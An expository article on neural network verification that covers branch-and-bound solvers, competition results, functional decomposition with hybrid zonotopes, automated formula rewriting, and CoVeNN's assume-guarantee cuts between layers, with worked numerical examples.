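# Functional decomposition in neural network verification, and whether automata learning can automate it

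## What it means to verify a neural network in parts

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and the sets of interest are usually infinite, such as all images within a small distance of one photograph or all positions and speeds that an approaching aircraft could have. Programs called solvers produce the proofs, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Functional decomposition aims to reduce this time by writing the network's function as a combination of simpler functions, proving something about each, and combining the proofs. The hard part is choosing the pieces and stating what each may assume about the others. In ordinary software verification, researchers have partly automated this step with automata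 learning, a family of algorithms that reconstruct a finite-state machine from a system's behaviour. Whether the same idea could work inside a neural network is an open question.

### Networks and verification queries

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. The result, Wx + b, is an affine map of x. The layer then passes every entry through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Verification research deals mostly with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with L layers therefore computes

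f = A_L ∘ σ ∘ A_(L−1) ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ A₁,

where A₁ to A_L are the affine maps, σ is the activation, and ∘ means "after". The last layer often has no activation, as here.

A verification query is the question of whether the output f(x) of a network f meets a given condition for every input x in a set X. The condition may be a safety rule, for example that one output of a collision-avoidance network stays below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It may also be local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input leave the network's answer the same. Solvers work on the negation, which is whether some input in X violates the condition. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a query by a region of inputs and a region of undesired outputs. The result is SAT (satisfiable) if some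 input in the first region produces an output in the second, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which is what an engineer hopes for, if no such counterexample exists.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases, and how solvers cope with them

A ReLU unit is active when its input is zero or more, and inactive otherwise. Once a solver fixes this phase for every unit, each max disappears and f reduces to one affine map, valid on the region of inputs that produce those phases. A linear program can settle the query there quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, some of which no input produces. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft and have served as a standard test since 2017, have 300 units each, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

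A constraint solver gives each neuron a variable, writes the network as a set of equations, adds the negated property, and searches for values that satisfy everything at once. The solver Marabou works this way at its core. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that splits a ReLU into its two phases when necessary and uses linear programming between splits.

Bound propagation avoids enumerating cases. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the function can produce and possibly others. The crudest version keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Symbolic versions keep linear expressions in the inputs, which preserve some of the dependencies between neurons.

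Branch and bound joins the two, and most current solvers use it. The solver propagates bounds and, if they do not settle the query, splits it into subproblems, typically by fixing the phase of one unit, then propagates again in each. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], feed two ReLU units:

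x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output is x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1. The property is that x₅ never exceeds 0. Plain ranges put x₃ between 0 and 2.5 and x₄ between 0 and 2, which gives only x₅ ≤ 1. The solver then supposes that x₄ is inactive. Now x₅ ≤ −1, and that branch is closed. In the other branch x₄ is active, so x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. That forces x₃ to be at least 0.5 and hence active too, and with both phases fixed the output equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. One split has done the work of four cases. On real networks the saving is far larger, but it depends on the bounds being tight enough to close branches early.

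A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, since a failure to prove the property may only mean that the computed ranges were too wide. Marabou's core search is both sound and complete for networks made of piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. In practice, a complete method often reaches its time limit before it settles a query.

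### What solvers can handle now

The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the best common measure of how well verification tools perform. Organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Tools have also improved on older tests. The ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per query.

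Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The kind of nonlinearity, the size of the input set and the way the network was trained matter more. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. Those queries range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 input values, and fewer units can change phase when the input set is smaller, so the result does not set a general size limit. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries about the competition's two vision transformers, which have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Transformers multiply and divide neuron values by one another, which is harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the queries that simple bound propagation could already prove. On another benchmark, of image classifiers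 trained specifically to be verifiable, the winner settled 63% of a sample weighted towards hard cases.

On the transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT received credit for all 200 proofs, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the competition had little chance of detecting errors in them. The organisers do not know the right answer to most queries, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if a rival produces a valid counterexample. This benchmark had been filtered to exclude nearly all queries that have a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

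A verification method that is sound on paper can also have an unsound implementation. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT (the solver from Duong and colleagues) had 94, and a new tool, Agate, had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Decomposition adds proofs and links between them, and each is another place where an error can enter.

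### Three ways to divide a function

A functional decomposition writes f(x) as g(h₁(x), …, h_k(x)), where the solver can analyse g and the functions h₁ to h_k separately. The interface consists of the values that pass from the h's to g. An assumption is a condition on the interface that one part is proved to guarantee and the next part relies on. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses these linked proofs to prove a property of the whole. Three forms of decomposition recur in the literature, which differ in where the interface lies.

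In its smallest form, the interface is an intermediate variable inside a formula. Given y = max(x₁, x₂), Marabou's preparatory step adds two variables, a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, and requires both to be at least zero. The two cases of the max then become a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0, so a case split changes a variable's bound instead of adding an equation. Wu and colleagues report that this cuts the running time of their linear-programming engine by over half. The step loses no information, because the solver keeps the equations that relate the new variables to the old ones. A solver loses information only if it drops those equations and keeps just a range of values for each new variable.

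A larger form cuts the network between layers into a chain of subnetworks, as the compositional verifier CoVeNN does. Suppose f = f₂ ∘ f₁ and the goal is that f(x) lies in a set Y for every x in X. Pick a set A of intermediate values and prove two statements:

- for every x in X, f₁(x) lies in A;
- for every z in A, f₂(z) lies in Y.

The two proofs together imply the goal, whatever A is, so the method is sound and a bad choice of A can only make one of the proofs fail. A works exactly when it is large enough to contain all of f₁(X) and small enough to exclude every value that f₂ maps outside Y. If the property is true, f₁(X) itself meets both conditions. That set can be as complicated as the original problem, though, so the practical question is whether a simple set also meets them.

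The third form puts the interface between the network and the rest of the system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to systems that combine networks with conventional components. In the simplest rule, if one component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and another component guarantees A, then the whole system has P. For example, if a network estimates the distance to an obstacle and a conventional program applies the brakes, A might be that the estimate is never wrong by more than two metres. A solver for networks can check A, and a solver for control systems can check that the car stops given A. According to the paper, the main challenge is choosing suitable assumptions.

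Many VNN-COMP benchmarks had seams of this kind before their designers removed them. One benchmark joins a network that generates pictures of a car to another that estimates the car's distance, and presents them as a single network. A power-grid benchmark attaches the physical equations to the end of the network because the standard query format had no sines or cosines. A database benchmark replaces a tree of small networks with one larger network trained for the purpose, since tools could not handle the switch that selects a branch. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows several networks in one query. The old seams are not necessarily good places to cut, however. The picture generator takes five numbers and produces an image of at least 32 by 32 pixels, so an assumption at that seam would have to describe a five-dimensional family of images inside a space of more than a thousand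 dimensions. The joined network has only five inputs and may well be easier to verify.

All three forms differ from the splitting that branch and bound already does, which divides the domain. Splitting covers X with smaller sets, or sorts inputs by the phases they produce, and checks the same property of the same function f on each piece. Marabou can do either when running on several processors. By default, it divides the input ranges if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and otherwise splits on the phases. Splitting needs no assumptions because every piece still contains the whole function. Solvers can still reuse information across pieces. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of phases that turned out to be impossible and reuse them in later, narrower queries on the same network, with speedups of up to 1.9 times. These records describe which cases can occur, whereas an assumption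 in a decomposition describes the values that one function passes to another.

### An example with two units

Take a single input x in [−1, 1] and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The network computes the absolute value of x, and the largest value of y is 1. If we cut the network after the ReLU units and describe the interface by a range for each value, the tightest correct range for both h₁ and h₂ is [0, 1]. The best bound provable from these ranges alone is y ≤ 2, because the analysis of the second part must allow for h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. This bound is sound but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.

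The assumption h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 recovers the exact bound, but it must still be proved for the first part. This can be done without a case split. For t in [−1, 1], ReLU(t) ≤ (t + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. Symbolic bound propagation does this automatically because it keeps the bounds as expressions in x instead of reducing them to plain ranges. Splitting the input at 0 also works. For x ≥ 0, the second unit is off and y = x. For x ≤ 0, the first unit is off and y = −x. Both cases give y ≤ 1 without decomposing f or finding an assumption.

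In this case the assumption simply restates the goal, so the second part has nothing left to do. A different second part is more revealing. Keep h₁ and h₂ and let the output be

m = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂),

which equals the smaller of the two. One of them is always zero, so m is always 0. The assumption that served y so well now proves only m ≤ 1/2, since it permits h₁ = h₂ = 1/2. No collection of linear inequalities on h₁ and h₂ can do better. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, and any set cut out by linear inequalities that contains two points contains the midpoint between them. The proof needs an assumption of another shape, that h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0.

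| What the second part may assume | Bound on y | Bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1] | 2 | 1 |
| also h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ranges, and h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| true maximum | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network and the same cut. What can be proved depends on the interface, which consists of the cut's location and the kind of assumption allowed there. An assumption strong enough to prove one property may be too weak to prove another.

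Splitting the input domain raises a similar problem. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each in [0, 1], as x + ReLU(y − x). Its true maximum is 1, but plain ranges give 2 and symbolic bounds give 3/2. Repeatedly halving the range of x tightens the symbolic bound but never brings it to 1. After n halvings towards x = 1, with y still anywhere in [0, 1], the bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so seven halvings would prove a limit of 1.01 on that piece. A single cut along the line y = x is enough to prove a limit of 1, because the output is just y on one side and just x on the other. Their tool derives such slanted cuts from the units whose phase is undecided, and on ACAS Xu it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a solver that only halves input ranges. So a good division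 of the domain also depends on finding the right relation between values. A decomposition must, in addition, state that relation at the interface, where the inputs may no longer be visible.

### Finite automata and how to learn them

The assumption "h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0" sorts inputs into two cases and ignores everything else about them. A finite automaton similarly sorts sequences of symbols into finitely many cases, and its only memory of what it has read is the current case, called its state. It starts in a fixed state and reads symbols from a finite alphabet one at a time. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

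For example, a two-state automaton can read zeros and ones and accept the sequences that contain an even number of ones. Its states are "even" and "odd", and "even" is both the start state and the only accepting state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the automaton moves through odd, odd, even and odd, and rejects. It ends in the same state as it would after a single 1, so it processes any later input identically in both cases. An automaton is compact to the extent that many different input histories allow later input to be handled in the same way.

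Automata learning infers such a machine for a system whose inner workings may be unknown or too complicated to use. Some methods learn from a fixed set of example sequences, while others, such as the L* algorithm, query the system. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a given sequence. Once the learner has built a candidate automaton from the answers, an equivalence query checks whether it matches the system on every sequence. If it doesn't, the reply includes a sequence on which the two differ, and the learner uses that sequence to add or separate states before trying again. Assumptions learned this way don't have to be written by hand, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* cites learning as one of the techniques that have made assume-guarantee reasoning more automatic. In software, the symbols are often already defined, such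 as the calls one component makes to another, but the interface inside a neural network carries real numbers, so a person or a program must decide which numbers count as the same symbol before learning can start.

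## Rewriting a network's formulas as functions of one variable

A program can keep adding intermediate variables, as Marabou does for a max, until every line of a formula is a simple function of one or two numbers. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) uses this rewriting to compute all the states that a system controlled by a neural network can reach. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that automate the rewriting.

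### One new variable for each step

For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the rewriting produces a list of variables:

w_j = x_j, for j = 1, …, n
w_j = h_j(w_i, w_k), for j = n + 1, …, n + K, with i and k both smaller than j.

Each h_j takes one or two earlier variables, and the last m variables are the outputs. Siefert and colleagues also allow affine functions to take any number of arguments, because their method represents these functions exactly.

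One of their examples is a pendulum with angle x₁, angular velocity x₂ and motor torque u. A tenth of a second later, its velocity is approximately

x₂ + sin(x₁) + x₂cos(x₁)/20 + u/10.

The inputs are w₁, w₂ and w₃. With w₄ = sin(w₁), w₅ = cos(w₁) and w₆ = w₅w₂, the new velocity is w₂ + w₄ + w₃/10 + w₆/20. This rewrites a function of three inputs as two functions of one variable, one product and a weighted sum.

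A plain ReLU network already has this form, since each unit applies a one-variable function to an affine sum. Rewriting is useful only where the network, or the system around it, multiplies or divides variables or uses curved functions such as sine.

Rewriting a formula with many inputs reduces the number of samples needed to approximate it. Suppose a program samples 20 values of each input and joins the results with flat pieces. Without rewriting, two inputs need 400 samples and ten inputs need 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. After rewriting, no part has more than two inputs, so each part needs at most 400 samples, and the total grows with the number of steps in the formula. A formula with more inputs usually has more steps, but the total grows exponentially with the number of inputs only if the number of steps does.

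### A theorem that promises a decomposition

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957, shows that a decomposition into one-variable functions and sums always exists. Any continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ can take the form

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 0 to 2n, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ_q and φ_{q,p} is a continuous function of one variable. For two inputs, that means ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ.

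Siefert and colleagues use the theorem to estimate how their method scales. For n inputs, they count 2n² + n one-variable functions per output. With ten inputs, that is 210 functions, or 4,200 samples at 20 per function. Their count leaves out the 2n + 1 outer functions, but the total would still grow quadratically if they were included.

The estimate's weak point is that it holds the number of samples per function fixed. The theorem guarantees only that the functions are continuous. In the known constructions the inner functions are very irregular, so an accurate piecewise-linear approximation may need an enormous number of segments. The theorem also gives no practical way to find a good decomposition of a particular function. Siefert and colleagues acknowledge that decompositions differ from system to system, are not unique and can be hard to find. In practice they start from the formula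 and follow its order of operations, which works for polynomials, trigonometric functions and Boolean logic.

### Products, and the price of splitting them

Multiplication takes two arguments, but an identity from school algebra reduces it to squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

The sum and the difference are affine, so the only nonlinear parts are two squares of one variable each. Siefert and colleagues compared this rewriting with sampling the product on a two-dimensional grid, at similar accuracy. They measured the resulting set's size partly by its number of two-way switches. The squares needed ten switches to the grid's five at the coarsest setting, but only 34 to the grid's 122 at the finest.

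The identity is exact, but computing with ranges alone loses information here too. If x and y lie in [0, 1], then x + y lies in [0, 2] and its square in [0, 4], while x − y lies in [−1, 1] and its square in [0, 1]. Subtracting the ranges of the squares and dividing by 4 gives [−0.25, 1], although the product is never negative. Multiplying the original ranges gives the correct range, [0, 1]. The value −0.25 comes from combining x + y = 0 with x − y = 1, which would require y to be −0.5.

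Keeping the equations avoids the loss, as it does with Marabou's added variables. If the bounds on each square are then off by at most 0.01, the bounds on the product are off by at most 0.005.

An earlier system, *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), rewrites the product xy as exp(log x + log y). This is valid only for positive numbers, so *OVERT* first shifts and rescales both variables to keep them above zero. It applies this method to the equations of motion of systems controlled by a neural network. It leaves the network itself unchanged because solvers already accept ReLU units.

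OVERT rewrites sin(x² + y − log z), for example, as

v₃ = x², v₄ = v₃ + y, v₇ = log z, v₈ = v₄ − v₇, v₁₁ = sin(v₈).

It then replaces each nonlinear equation with two inequalities that keep the variable between a lower and an upper chain of line segments. Where a curve bends upwards, chords between points on the curve form the upper chain and tangents form the lower one. OVERT places the joints to minimise the area between chain and curve. For x², this spaces the upper joints evenly, and a chord of width d rises at most d²/4 above the curve, so doubling the number of segments cuts the error to a quarter. The bounds remain valid even if a joint is badly placed, though they are looser. A standard optimiser then solves the network and the bounds together as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

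OVERT passes every rewritten line to the optimiser as a separate constraint, so the problem can become very large. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) combines the bounds before solving. Its method puts the one-variable functions of a formula on a shared grid of points and computes upper and lower bounds for the whole formula there. The paper reports better performance than OVERT's verifier and CORA, a widely used reachability tool, on a set of benchmarks. But the grid contains every combination of coordinates, so its size multiplies with each variable in the formula. The method therefore suits expressions with few variables, such as a car's speed times the cosine of its heading, which has two.

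### Hybrid zonotopes

Siefert and colleagues store the rewritten function as a single geometric object. The simplest version is a zonotope, the set of all points formed by starting at a fixed point c and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Two vectors in a plane produce a parallelogram. Linear equations between the coefficients restrict the shape, and with enough vectors and equations it can be any bounded convex polytope.

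A hybrid zonotope also has switches, which take only the values −1 and 1. It consists of all points

c + Gξ + Hδ, subject to Aξ + Bδ = d,

where ξ lists the slider positions and δ the switch positions. The literature calls them continuous and binary factors. Each setting of the switches leaves one convex polytope, possibly empty, so k switches can describe up to 2ᵏ polytopes without listing them. The graph of ReLU over [−1, 1], meaning the set of all pairs (t, ReLU(t)), is two line segments, and one switch is enough to represent it exactly.

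To build the graph of a whole function, the method starts with the set of inputs and goes through the list of variables. For each w_j, it adds a dimension and keeps only the points that satisfy w_j = h_j(w_i, w_k), or an over-approximation of that relation. Siefert and colleagues prove that over-approximating any step over-approximates the result, so the method is sound. Sizes add from step to step instead of multiplying.

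The choice of bounds also affects the size of the resulting set. *Special ordered sets* join points on a curve with straight segments, and the method then widens the result by a known error. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) compares them with OVERT's separate upper and lower chains for a function of one variable. With 19 switches each, its formulas give 42 continuous factors for the special ordered set and 76 for OVERT. The two also differ in accuracy, so the smaller set isn't necessarily better.

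The worst case is still exponential with compact storage, because a solver must show that no setting of the switches reaches a forbidden point.

In the experiments too, the work shifts from building the set to using it. In one benchmark, a network with two hidden layers of 25 ReLU units controls a pendulum. From a small set of starting positions, Siefert and colleagues' method took 312 seconds to compute the reachable states over one second of motion. Three other tools took less than a second each, and a fourth, NNV, took 2,086 seconds. From a larger starting set, the new method was the only one to finish without its error growing out of control, and it took 40 minutes. The other tools ran with settings chosen for the small set, although Siefert and colleagues looked for better ones and found none. NNV could also handle the larger set once they divided it into 160 pieces. Of the new method's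 total time, building the sets and stepping them forward took only eight seconds, while over 96% was spent periodically replacing the accumulated set with a simpler one.

The method did better on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with nine networks, where the previous advisory determines which network runs next. For a limited range of heights and climb rates, Siefert and colleagues computed which advisories could follow one another. Starting from "clear of conflict", only four advisories could occur, so they could leave out five of the nine networks. They built a set for the remaining system in 2.8 seconds and found a violation of the safety property in another 0.8 seconds. This reduction was possible because the advisories form a small, finite interface that the benchmark's designers had already defined.

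### Automating the rewriting

In the earlier work a person wrote out each list of variables. Glunt and colleagues automate this in three stages.

Their program first uses a standard method, the shunting-yard algorithm, to put the formula into reverse Polish notation, which places each operator after its arguments. For example, x + y × z becomes x y z × +. The program then reads this from left to right and puts numbers and variables on a stack. When it reaches an operator, it takes the operator's arguments off the stack, creates a new variable w_j for the result and puts w_j on the stack. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula.

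This first pass can create duplicates. From sin(x) + sin(x)² it produces

w₂ = sin(w₁), w₃ = sin(w₁), w₄ = w₃², w₅ = w₂ + w₄.

The repetition wastes space and weakens the bounds, since separate approximations of w₂ and w₃ can take different values for the same x. Suppose each is accurate to within 0.1 and the true sine is −1, so the correct value of w₂ + w₃² is 0. If w₂ and w₃ vary independently between −1.1 and −0.9, the sum ranges from −0.29 to 0.31. If they must be equal, it ranges only from −0.09 to 0.11. The second algorithm therefore compares each new expression with the existing ones and reuses any match. Its running time grows with the square of the formula's length.

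The third algorithm merges steps that depend on a single variable. Glunt and colleagues use the example

cos(sin(x₁x₂)) + sin(cos(sin(x₁x₂))) + sin(x₁x₂).

After the second algorithm, the formula has two inputs, the product w₃ = x₁x₂, and five further variables that depend on the inputs only through w₃. The algorithm draws the variables as a network of arrows and looks for two where every path forward from the first passes through the second, and every path back from the second passes through the first. It can then replace the steps between them with one function, here sin(w₃) + cos(sin(w₃)) + sin(cos(sin(w₃))). A program approximates this more complicated curve only once, so errors no longer accumulate along the chain.

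The algorithms start from a given formula and do not search for a better one. For example, they produce two squares from x² − y² and a product from (x + y)(x − y). These formulas are equal everywhere but can lead to different bounds, so a person or another program still has to choose the formula.

### A small recurrent network

Glunt and colleagues applied their method to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, the hidden state h and the cell state c. At each step it computes

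c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t c̃_t, h_t = o_t tanh(c_t),

entry by entry. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of each value passes through. The gates and the candidate value c̃ depend on the current input and the previous hidden state. The rewriting turns the multiplications of varying quantities into squares with the identity for xy.

The test network had five hidden nodes and was trained to predict the next value of a noisy sine wave from the current one. Its decomposition had over 100 scalar variables, too many to write out comfortably by hand, and the second and third algorithms did not shorten it. The resulting hybrid zonotope had 8,841 continuous factors, 4,295 binary factors and 4,615 equations. Only 681 of the 2⁴²⁹⁵ settings of the binary factors were feasible.

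These 681 pieces cover one prediction step, with the hidden and cell states fixed at their values after 800 points of training data, so the whole network is a function of one number, the current input. An ordinary one-dimensional approximation could handle it, and the logic of the third algorithm would allow the entire calculation to be merged into one function. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether decomposition avoids exponential growth as the number of inputs increases. Over several steps, the ten numbers in the two states would also vary, f_t c_{t−1} would become another product of two varying quantities, and each step would add thousands of switches. Glunt and colleagues report no running time and do not prove a safety property of the network.

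Their other example is a hybrid automaton, a machine whose current mode determines how a continuous quantity changes. It has a state x, an input u and three modes:

- if x ≥ 0, the next state is 2x;
- if x < 0 and x + u − 1 < 0, it is x + u − 1;
- if x < 0 and x + u − 1 ≥ 0, it is 2.

The program calculates the active mode from two yes-or-no tests, multiplies the outcome for each of the first two modes by an indicator that is 1 in that mode and 0 otherwise, and adds the results. The next state is w₁₁ + w₁₂ + 2w₉, where w₁₁ and w₁₂ are these two products and w₉ is the indicator of the last mode. (The formula printed in the paper is w₁₀ + w₁₁ + 2w₁₂, which gives 6 instead of 2 when x = 1 and u = 0.) The merging step reduces the list from 16 variables to 13. A person wrote this automaton, including its modes, and the program only translates it. Extracting an automaton from a trained recurrent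 network is a separate problem.

### Softmax

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine multiplication with another function of many inputs, the softmax. It turns scores x₁, …, x_k into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_k)).

A program could split this into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. With two scores, each in [0, 1], the exponentials lie between 1 and e, their sum lies between 2 and 2e, and ranges alone put p₁ between 0.18 and 1.36. The true range is 0.27 to 0.73. Dividing top and bottom by e^(x₁) gives

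p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(x₂ − x₁)),

and now the same range arithmetic gives exactly the right answer. The corresponding formula also gives exact ranges for longer lists of scores. But separate ranges still allow both outputs to be 0.73 at once, although they must add up to 1. This is the same loss as in the |x| example.

A verifier can handle softmax without decomposing it into functions of one variable. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes an extension of Marabou that treats softmax and multiplication as activations with several inputs. It places affine bounds above and below each output. It also bounds combinations of two or three neurons in a layer, such as their sum or difference, to recover relations between neurons that are lost when each is bounded separately. A scoring rule chooses the neurons by estimating where a case split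 would help most.

Shmuel and Katz tried this on 36 queries about a digit classifier that contains ReLU units, multiplication and softmax. Marabou settled 10 with separate bounds and 29 with the selected combinations. When they added combinations throughout the network, it settled all 36 but took an average of 1.8 hours per query. The other two versions each averaged less than a minute on the queries they settled. All 36 queries concern small changes to one image, and the classifier is a fully connected network, so the results are little evidence of how the approach would perform on a transformer.

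## Cutting a network between its layers

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which makes far fewer cuts than the rewriting methods. CoVeNN divides a network into two or three large blocks of layers and passes them to an existing solver one at a time, without changing the formulas inside each block. Three of the paper's four authors also built NeuralSAT.

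Networks are cut between their layers mainly to save memory. Leading solvers compute their bounds on a graphics card, which usually has less memory than the computer around it, and a solver that runs out of memory gives no answer. The version of the paper submitted for review tests α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on image classifiers of increasing depth, using a card with 24 GB of memory. These classifiers consist of residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers on its main path and a third on a bypass around them. Both solvers handled up to nine blocks but ran out of memory on all ten queries with twelve.

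### The rule and the cuts

Let ⟨A, N, G⟩ mean that the output of N satisfies G for every input that satisfies A. CoVeNN joins its proofs with the usual rule for a chain of two parts, where I is the assumption:

if ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, then ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩.

For a network cut into K parts, N = N_K ∘ … ∘ N₁, the solver must prove K statements ⟨γ_(k−1), N_k, γ_k⟩. Here γ₀ describes the permitted inputs, γ_K is the property to prove, and the conditions between them are assumptions.

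Cutting a network in two can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. Forty undecided ReLU units have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of phases, about a trillion. If each part has twenty undecided units, the two parts have at most 2 × 2²⁰ combinations in total, about two million. But a loose assumption can leave more units undecided in N₂ than an analysis of the whole network would.

CoVeNN chooses its cuts automatically, using four heuristics:

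- A cut should fall at the input of a layer, so that the pieces have a form that solvers support well.
- Few values should cross it, since the assumption has to describe them all.
- It should come late in the network, so that the solver follows more of the computation before CoVeNN reduces the result to ranges.
- The parts should be as large as the solver can manage, which keeps their number small.

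It is preferable for few values to cross a cut, so a residual network is better cut between blocks than through one, where the cut would cross both the main path and the bypass. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small code and then rebuilds it, so few values cross a cut at the code. The experiments vary the solver and the refinement settings but not the cuts, so they don't show how much the choice of cut matters.

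### Proposing an assumption and loosening it

CoVeNN begins with a rough pass in which the solver computes a range for each output of N₁, uses those ranges as the input set for N₂, and continues through the last subnetwork. If the final ranges prove the property, CoVeNN stops. The ranges are over-approximations, so each subnetwork's outputs are already guaranteed to fall within them for every input in its input set.

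If they don't, CoVeNN tries to tighten the ranges, for up to four rounds. In each round it takes every part except the last and does the following:

1. It uses gradients to search for inputs that make each output as small or as large as possible. The part really produces these values, so no correct range can be narrower than the sampled one.
2. It proposes a range between the sampled range [L_s, U_s] and the rough range [L_r, U_r], a fraction F of the way out: L = L_s − F(L_s − L_r) and U = U_s + F(U_r − U_s).
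3. It selects the P neurons with the widest ranges and has the solver try to prove the proposed bounds for them.
4. Where a proof fails, it loosens the bound by just enough to make it valid.

The last step is possible because the solver returns a bound even when it can't prove the proposal. To prove Y ≥ L, it computes a lower bound on Y − L. If that bound is zero or more, the proposal holds. If it is −0.5, the solver has still proved Y ≥ L − 0.5, which CoVeNN can use. At the end of each round, the solver tries the last part of the network again with the new ranges.

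The submitted version illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1], and the property that output y₁ exceeds output y₂. N₁ passes two values, n₁ and n₂, to N₂. The rough pass puts them in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], which is too wide to prove the property. Sampling gives [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. With F = 0.5, the proposed lower bound for n₁ is

−2 − 0.5 × (−2 + 5) = −3.5,

and the same calculation for the other bounds gives [−3.5, 3.5] and [−7, 7]. (The submitted version prints [−3, 3] and [−5, 5], which contradicts its own formula, and Duong and colleagues' conference slides repeat the error.)

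In the example, the solver proves the ranges [−4, 4] for n₁ and [−7, 7] for n₂. So the proposal for n₂ holds, and CoVeNN loosens each bound on n₁ by 0.5. The area N₂ has to handle shrinks from 200 to 112, and the solver proves that y₁ exceeds y₂ on this smaller set.

### What the cuts gained

The evaluation runs 20 queries on each of seven networks, four residual classifiers and three autoencoders, using the 24 GB card with a limit of one hour per query. The queries allow small changes to an image. The classifiers must keep their answer, and the autoencoders must still produce something close to the original image.

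| Network | Layers | Parts | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 1–2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
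| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
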